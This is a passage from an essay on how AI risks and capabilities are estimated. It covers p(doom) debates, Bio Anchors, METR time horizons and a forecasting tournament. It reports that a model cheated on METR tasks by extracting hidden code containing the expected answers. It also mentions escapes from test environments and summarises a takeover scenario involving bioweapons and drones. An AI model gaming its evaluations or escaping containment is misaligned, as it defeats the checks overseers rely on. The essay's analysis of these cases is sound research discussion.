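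Narayanan and Kapoor then recommend cautiously pursuing some measures that don't clearly pass both. Open releases and more competition would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they concede that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Suppose open releases bring a benefit of 1 if AI stays normal and a loss of 99 if someone builds a dangerous superintelligence. On a simple calculation, open releases are worthwhile only if a dangerous superintelligence is less than 1% likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they doubt that anyone can estimate the gains and losses, and because they think concentrating AI in a few companies creates its own dangers. But their advice still relies on some view of how likely a dangerous superintelligence is.

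The 2024 essay contains similar judgements. It describes restrictions on AI development as "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is itself a claim about probabilities. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her p(doom) of 15% optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the figure was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic. This puts their limit for optimism at about 0.015%, which suggests they have a fairly definite idea of what a low risk would be, though it isn't an estimate of the risk itself.

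Their argument works well against a law whose only justification is the average answer to a survey. But when two sensible policies conflict, officials have to judge which danger is more likely, and leaving out the number makes that judgement harder to examine.

### Keeping estimates private

The critics who wrote after Hubinger's post were more concerned with the public than with governments. Gold argues that when people without technical training hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company, they assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists who forecast Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biology, while researchers who forecast extinction have nothing comparable. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but objects to announcing them.

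Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, a famous researcher's reputation takes the place of a method, and averaging many people's hunches only produces another hunch. The claim about averaging is too strong, because averaging can reduce errors that differ from person to person. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more careful objection that it can't remove a bias everyone shares.

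Shendruk also changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cut the period by more than half. The mistake supports the worry that qualifications get lost when people repeat a number. It is easy to spot because the original claim had a deadline.

Gold would instead warn people in words and explain how things could go wrong. Valentine agrees that bare numbers mislead but is less hopeful about the alternatives. A phrase such as "a small but serious chance" hides the speaker's estimate. Quoting the median from a survey is accurate, but it gives other people's opinion. Valentine thinks a researcher who declined to give a number and said that the risk is far too high would convey almost nothing.

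Saying nothing can also mislead. If a safety researcher goes to work at an AI company every day and never mentions extinction, outsiders may reasonably conclude that the researcher isn't worried. And if only the most careful people withhold their estimates, the public will hear mainly from less careful people.

Gold's proposal still lets people describe the risk in words, but listeners could misread "a serious risk" as badly as Kennedy misread "a fair chance". Withholding the number is better only if misreading the words does less harm than mistaking a guess for a measurement, and that depends on how readers respond. Gold's worry seems well founded for a short post that millions of people will see, but it is much weaker for a long document that explains where the number came from.

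Shendruk also suspects a motive, since talk of extinction may benefit AI companies by drawing attention away from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts outside the companies are just as concerned and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Someone who thinks all such percentages are hunches won't be persuaded by that result, but it does show that people outside the companies have similar hunches. The survey also found that 72% of the researchers wanted more priority for safety research, an opinion that doesn't depend on having a method for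 calculating p(doom).

### Talking about how harm would happen

Publishing numbers may also crowd out more useful discussion. Harford doubts that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start talking about how to regulate AI or prevent a disaster. He thinks the mainframe planners who never asked what form computing would take should have hired a science-fiction writer.

The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford adds that readers "may or may not find this reassuring". A reader can't tell from these figures alone whether to worry about engineered diseases, cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, which call for different precautions.

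Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the complaint more exact with a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could damage, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. For a flood, these might be the yearly chance that the river overflows, the value of the nearby houses and the share of that value the water would destroy. In claims about extinction, the exposure is every human life, but Benthall finds the hazard poorly defined because "AI" isn't a precise event. Without a defined event, it is also hard to estimate how vulnerable people are.

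This is a good reason to ask for a mechanism along with the number, but it doesn't show that numbers stop people from discussing mechanisms. Carlsmith's and Thorstad's step-by-step probabilities, for example, made it easier to see which mechanisms they needed to discuss.

Scenarios have weaknesses too. AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, describes in detail how a superintelligent AI could release biological weapons and use drones to hunt down the survivors. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) treats this story with open disbelief. Each extra detail gives critics something specific to examine, but it also makes the whole story less likely. Rejecting the drones doesn't show that extinction is improbable, and such vivid details may lead some readers to overestimate its probability.

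Pinker objects mainly to the reasoning behind the estimates. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI build long abstract arguments from "one dubious assumption after another". In the 2026 exchange, he points out that Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction through AI, between one in five and one in three, is higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes the estimate easier to grasp and perhaps harder to believe, but the betting odds come from people who have money at stake and will learn in 2028 whether they were right.

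In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) says he appreciates the value of bets but suggests that they should be "over verifiable predictions". That would rule out a bet on extinction but still allow many bets on AI's abilities. He doesn't argue in the letter that people should withhold estimates based on thin evidence, and he has made predictions about AI's abilities himself. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, but GPT-4 did.

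### Forming no estimate at all

Hardly any of these critics say that people shouldn't have a private probability. That view would follow most naturally if the evidence were so poor that every number from 0 to 1 was equally defensible. But treating every number as equally defensible amounts to holding a range of 0 to 1, and someone who holds that range has the same inability to learn from evidence.

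Gowers shows how hard it is to do without numbers, even for someone who is very unsure. He doesn't offer an estimate, but he considers what he would owe his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He uses the figure to identify a level of risk at which his life would have to change. A vague phrase would have given readers less idea of what he meant.

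In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, yet they call the future they describe "the median outcome". A median has half the probability on each side, so the phrase is a rough probability statement about the pace of change, though it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

People can decline to settle on a precise number, and on a question like this many probably should. But it is much harder to decide how much to do about a risk with no view on whether it is closer to 30% or one in a million.

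### Evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of ability or effects on the economy. These events aren't unique or especially rare, so a forecaster's success on some is evidence of skill at predicting others. But it is hard to choose milestones that matter. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which doesn't show whether AI can replace workers. They would rather see studies of how people do their jobs with AI, and forecasts of changes in employment or military spending on AI.

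They are also more willing to consider a forecast whose author explains the method and the evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning but reject its numbers as a guide to policy. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report the average of researchers' guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor want research on loss of control to test the assumptions behind the danger. *AI as Normal Technology* compares catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and further measurements showed it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk from misaligned AI is zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet. The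 asteroid comparison is only partly convincing, since the danger from AI also depends on what people choose to build.

One of the assumptions can be tested now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems important powers only after they have behaved reliably in less important work, so that a dangerously literal or careless system would fail early. The escapes from test environments that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 count against relying too heavily on this safeguard. These incidents are the kind of observable evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, though they don't show that such a system could cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor leave policymakers to decide how much of this evidence would justify restricting AI development.

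## Two capability estimates made from little data: Bio Anchors and METR time horizons

People can check estimates of AI capabilities much sooner than estimates of extinction, so early capability estimates are some evidence of whether rough numbers deserve weight. Two have been especially influential. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, forecast when AI would reach human-level ability. Since 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has estimated how long a software task can be before an AI model is as likely to fail as to succeed. Cotra had to guess several of her inputs. METR runs experiments, but its tasks have been becoming too easy for the best models.

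### How Cotra arrived at the 2050s

Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer would have enough computation to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten, begins with GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, which took about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

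Nobody knew how much computation AGI would take, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. The most natural one started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another counted the computation in the brains of all the animals that lived during evolution, most of which were nematode worms. She also considered whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years, since longer plans would need more training. She then gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

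The rest of the model concerned how quickly developers would close the gap. Companies could spend more, chips could get cheaper, and better algorithms could get more out of each FLOP. Multiplying these together gives the growth of "effective compute". In a simplified version of the calculation, with steady growth,

years to AGI = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth).

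Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year from 2020, AGI arrives in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7 times a year, AGI arrives in less than 12 years, in 2032. A tenfold mistake about how much computation AGI needs moves the first date by less than two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, and less on the anchors than their strangeness would suggest.

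Cotra's own model was more elaborate, with a median of 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to 2043.

### The input that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had five years of data that the earlier forecasters lacked. Alexander used the comparison to judge Cotra's work too. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their main mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency actually rose by about 200% a year, or threefold. On a logarithmic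 scale, this difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in the growth rate.

Cotra took her figure mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model, and recorded how much computation each needed. The newest needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Later research showed that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while building the most capable AI is a hard one.

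Cotra then assumed even slower progress than the paper reported, about 30% a year instead of the 68% implied by a halving time of 16 months. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained an AGI whose compute requirements they could try to reduce. This was a kind of shrinkage, and it moved the estimate the wrong way, but it caused less error than the choice of evidence. If she had used the paper's rate unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 4.7 times a year, and the date in the simplified example would have moved only from 2042 to 2038.

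When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander thinks this vindicates the general approach, since correcting a couple of inputs would have produced a remarkable forecast. But Davidson's model includes AI speeding up its own development, so Crox's result is not a rerun of Cotra's original, and nobody can yet check 2030 against the arrival of AGI. Alexander says the date matches current opinion, but many people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth in computing that went into the corrected model.

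Cotra was open about this weak point, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She also provided an interactive version so that readers could try other values. But the published spread of dates didn't reflect that much doubt. It gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the middle of the range of dates forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single fixed values instead of distributions for important inputs, including algorithmic efficiency.

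### What the critics saw

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the error in advance. He argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and that many of Cotra's were loose guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which has held up so far. He also briefly warned against putting much trust in the algorithmic forecast, because it came from one paper on image recognition.

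Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s because, if existing methods were going to take that long, people would look for better ones and probably find them. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late but wrong about why, since existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. Whether Alexander is right about the cause depends on what counts as a new approach. Around 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and progress sped up. Alexander considers this too small a change to have invalidated the forecast, while some of his critics think it is exactly what Yudkowsky predicted.

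They also disagree about the anchors. Alexander says the highest and lowest ones cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the result. That isn't much of a reason to have included the nematodes. An average of good and bad guesses can land near the good ones by luck, and Alexander admits it is "still hard to tell" whether this one did.

A harsher reply to the review is that social pressure shaped the conclusion. On this view, an institution can easily commission a long report full of equations, and the person it chooses will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock their colleagues. The effort and the graphs then make the conclusion look better supported than it is. This criticism has some merit. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the algorithmic figure, and an unconscious wish to sound reasonable could affect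 that judgment. Her smaller errors also pointed towards later dates.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Three independent errors would all fall in the same direction by chance one time in four. Cotra gave technical reasons for her adjustment, and removing it in the simplified example changes the date by only about four years. Anyone can make the same accusation about a forecast they dislike, including forecasts of AGI by 2030 from people whose colleagues expect it by then. The accusation is still a good reason to ask forecasters for their figures before and after they adjust them by judgement. Cotra's readers could largely work out both sets of figures.

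In 2020, Bio Anchors gave readers a reason to think that AGI could arrive within their lifetimes and identified trends to watch. Publishing no estimate would have given them neither. But the report's date now looks about twenty years too late, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Someone choosing a research topic could still have benefited from the report. A government that put off its preparations because it took the small chance of AGI before the mid-2030s literally might have done better with no date at all.

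### How METR fits a time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, whose time horizons measure existing models instead of predicting future ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). It estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

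*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks METR was using by 2026. They are mostly software tasks, such as writing a function or training a small classifier, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks while being timed, typically with about four attempts at each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It couldn't get usable times for 29% of the tasks, so for those it had only an expert's estimate of how long the task takes.

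Each AI model then tries each task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, following a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply the curve falls. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the successes and failures. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task, a 50% chance with a 4-hour task and a 20% chance with a 16-hour task. With a β of 0.5 the curve is flatter, and the chances are 67%, 50% and 33%.

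METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 2-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, because it is usually several times faster than a person. It also does not mean that the AI has an even chance of succeeding at every 2-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

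METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much the result would vary if different data had been collected. METR draws groups of related tasks at random, with some groups repeated and others left out. It does the same with the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons. If a few tasks strongly influence the estimate, it will vary a lot between draws and the interval will be wide.

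### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to the technology site Aigazine. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

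The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, since none exceeds 30 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. If a bootstrap draw leaves out several of the long tasks it failed, little data remains to show where its success rate drops below half, and the estimate of that point falls far beyond METR's longest task.

METR then published an analysis of how much its other choices affected the result. The mistake was a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the strongest models' horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices had larger effects. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6, each compared with the corrected estimate.

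| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has not made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure seems paradoxical because giving the model extra successes lowers its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, where the curve had predicted almost certain success. A flatter curve fits those failures better, but also predicts more success on very long tasks. Removing the failures makes the fitted curve steeper, which raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to over two hours but lowers the 50% horizon.

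The estimate was lower on private tasks almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores were probably legitimate, but these few tasks still changed the estimate by 40%.

Errors in the human times push the highest estimates up, for a reason similar to the optimiser's curse. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of about four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include several whose lengths were overestimated. METR's adjustment for this is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

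Every figure in the table is inside the published interval, though the last is barely inside. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, and it considers the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap covers, a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the alternative analyses it tried mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so a reader in March 2026 would have been wise to treat "about 12 hours" as more likely too high than too low for tasks like METR's.

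Some corrections raise the estimates. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, found that including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If all the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be too low or too high by a factor of 2.3.

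### Why the trend is firmer than the figures

In the same reanalysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, but every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks. The true horizons are then 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours. Each is still twice the last, so the doubling time doesn't change. For the same reason, one of the original paper's main authors, writing on METR's website, could defend the trend while saying he had no idea whether the true horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The longest tasks were about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error of two or three times makes little difference to the trend.

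A bias that varies with task length is more serious. Most of the longest tasks have no timed human attempts. If experts overestimate how long these tasks take but not the short ones, progress will appear to speed up as models reach the long tasks, even if it isn't. METR's author credits a colleague with this objection and accepts that it could affect how much acceleration people see in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a related problem, that METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

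All this is harder to settle because the original suite had only about 170 tasks, few of them longer than two hours. METR's author says this was enough to measure the long-run trend, which was the researchers' aim, but became a problem as models improved. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and measured 14 of the 33 earlier models again. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if the new suite had shared no tasks with the old one.

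Nguyen and Fithian question how well human time measures difficulty for AI. They fitted more flexible curves to the relationship between the two, and these predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

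Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. This is fair, and it means that a doubled horizon doesn't imply that a model is twice as capable. We can still use the horizon to predict which software tasks a model will complete, if the tasks resemble METR's.

That proviso excludes a lot. METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It also warns that its tasks are much tidier than real work and suit someone with no background knowledge of the project, such as a new employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's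 and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people made these extrapolations from a different capability index, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's measurements. It does show that a number can mislead badly when people apply it to a different kind of work, and bootstrap intervals don't account for that error.

### Reporting at the edge of the task suite

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR decided not to highlight exact figures above this level and added a notice to its page that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

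"At least 16 hours" is more informative than "16 hours" because it indicates that the uncertainty is mostly upward. The model could have been far more capable than METR's tasks could show. But the phrase sounds firmer than the interval, which extends down to 8.5 hours, so readers need both the phrase and the interval.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates, one for each way it treated these attempts.

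| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said it didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

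METR could have published only the first figure, which followed the usual rule, and most readers would have thought that the model was slightly worse than Opus 4.6. By publishing all three, METR showed that the result depended on a scoring decision as well as on chance. Publishing a single figure with the usual interval would have hidden this, as would publishing nothing. However, anyone who wants a striking headline can quote "270 hours" and leave out the rest.

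METR also leaves some models out. Its page long listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon. METR explains that it publishes a figure once the model is public and it has a figure it can "stand behind". It also has limited staff, so a missing figure doesn't necessarily mean that a measurement failed. Sometimes METR gives a judgement in words. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

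Later that month METR updated the chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a figure first published in the technology publication The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

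METR also tested work that a program can't easily mark. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of extinction estimates, welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Reporting these results next to the time horizon makes readers less likely to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do any job that takes a week.

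### What readers learned from the horizons

The first estimates gave a forecast people could check. If a 50-minute horizon doubled every seven months from early 2025, it would reach about two and a half hours by February 2026. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was about twice the forecast. The original 50 minutes was uncertain by a factor of about two, so this comparison doesn't prove by itself that progress had sped up, but it was good evidence that the forecast wasn't too fast. Like Cotra's forecast, it was too slow if anything, but by a much smaller margin.

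Cotra's predictions show how to use a noisy figure without taking it literally. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The Opus 4.6 result appeared about five weeks later. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't trust the exact number, because there were few long tasks and experts had guessed the length of many of them, so she looked at the results behind it. Of the 19 tasks in the suite estimated to take more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these tasks were unusually well specified.

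She concluded that models would probably pass 100 hours on METR's kind of task by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The November reports of a working week suggest that this was too high and that her original range of 15 to 40 hours was more accurate than she later thought. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and "a working week" is imprecise.

The interval for Opus 4.6 was still informative in March. A company deciding whether AI could take on self-contained software tasks of several hours learned that it was worth a trial. A company that needed near-certain success learned much less, because METR can't estimate a 99% horizon without many more tasks, by one estimate about 300 varied ones at each length. A regulator whose rule applied only to horizons above 40 hours couldn't have told whether Opus 4.6 was covered. If METR had published nothing,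 all three would have had to rely on product announcements and impressive demonstrations.

Time horizons are least useful for predicting when much more powerful AI will arrive. The group AI Futures uses them to forecast when AI will be able to automate coding, and has to assume how much harder or easier each successive doubling will be. METR's author says there is little data on this, and that changing this assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

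## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show

When nobody has a trusted model, researchers can also ask many well-informed people and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is Tetlock, tried this on a large scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people worked on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. They explained their forecasts, argued online and could earn money for accuracy and persuasiveness.

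The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have long worried about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out.

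### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

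| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A single wrong assumption about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four failures, so they aren't independent.

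On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

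Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant near the bottom 3% of the tournament.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: predicting that nothing will change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is a poor guide to extinction risk, because a rule that predicts no change will be right about human survival every year until extinction happens.

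The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, shows why combining forecasts helps. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people give an event 10% and 50%. If it happens, they score 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while the midpoint of 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.13 and the midpoint scores 0.09. The midpoint's score is 0.04 better than the average either way, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. In each case one of the two people does better than the midpoint, but nobody knows beforehand which one.

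### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also checked whether people who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

This matters more than the accuracy scores when deciding how much weight a p(doom) deserves. A good record on other questions is the most obvious reason to believe one person's estimate over another's, and Hickman relied on it when suggesting whom policymakers should listen to. But the tournament's most accurate participants didn't lean towards 0.1% or towards 20%, so its results give readers no reason to favour a low estimate or a high one.

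It is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill has no bearing on estimates of extinction risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, because luck also affects the scores and can hide a real relationship. Suppose skill has a correlation of −0.3 with people's estimates of extinction risk but accounts for only a tenth of the variation in their scores. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then −0.3 × √0.1, or about −0.09, which a study of 169 people would usually fail to detect.

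The correlation could also be zero if skilled forecasters were much better at judging extinction risk. If the right answer were near the middle of the range of estimates, their estimates might cluster around it while less skilled forecasters' estimates fell on both sides. A better test would be whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do.

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is some reason to take the lower estimates seriously, but it is hard to interpret, because someone can predict a crowd's opinions well without knowing whether the crowd is right.

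Tetlock has more direct evidence about long-range forecasts, though it comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders, even at shorter range. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes.

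A forecast can still be useful when it looks 25 years ahead. A country usually needs many years to build a nuclear weapon, and a specialist can learn to recognise the signs. The specialists could also compare many countries, some of which had already built such weapons. People who forecast human extinction from AI also look far ahead, but they have no earlier cases to learn from.

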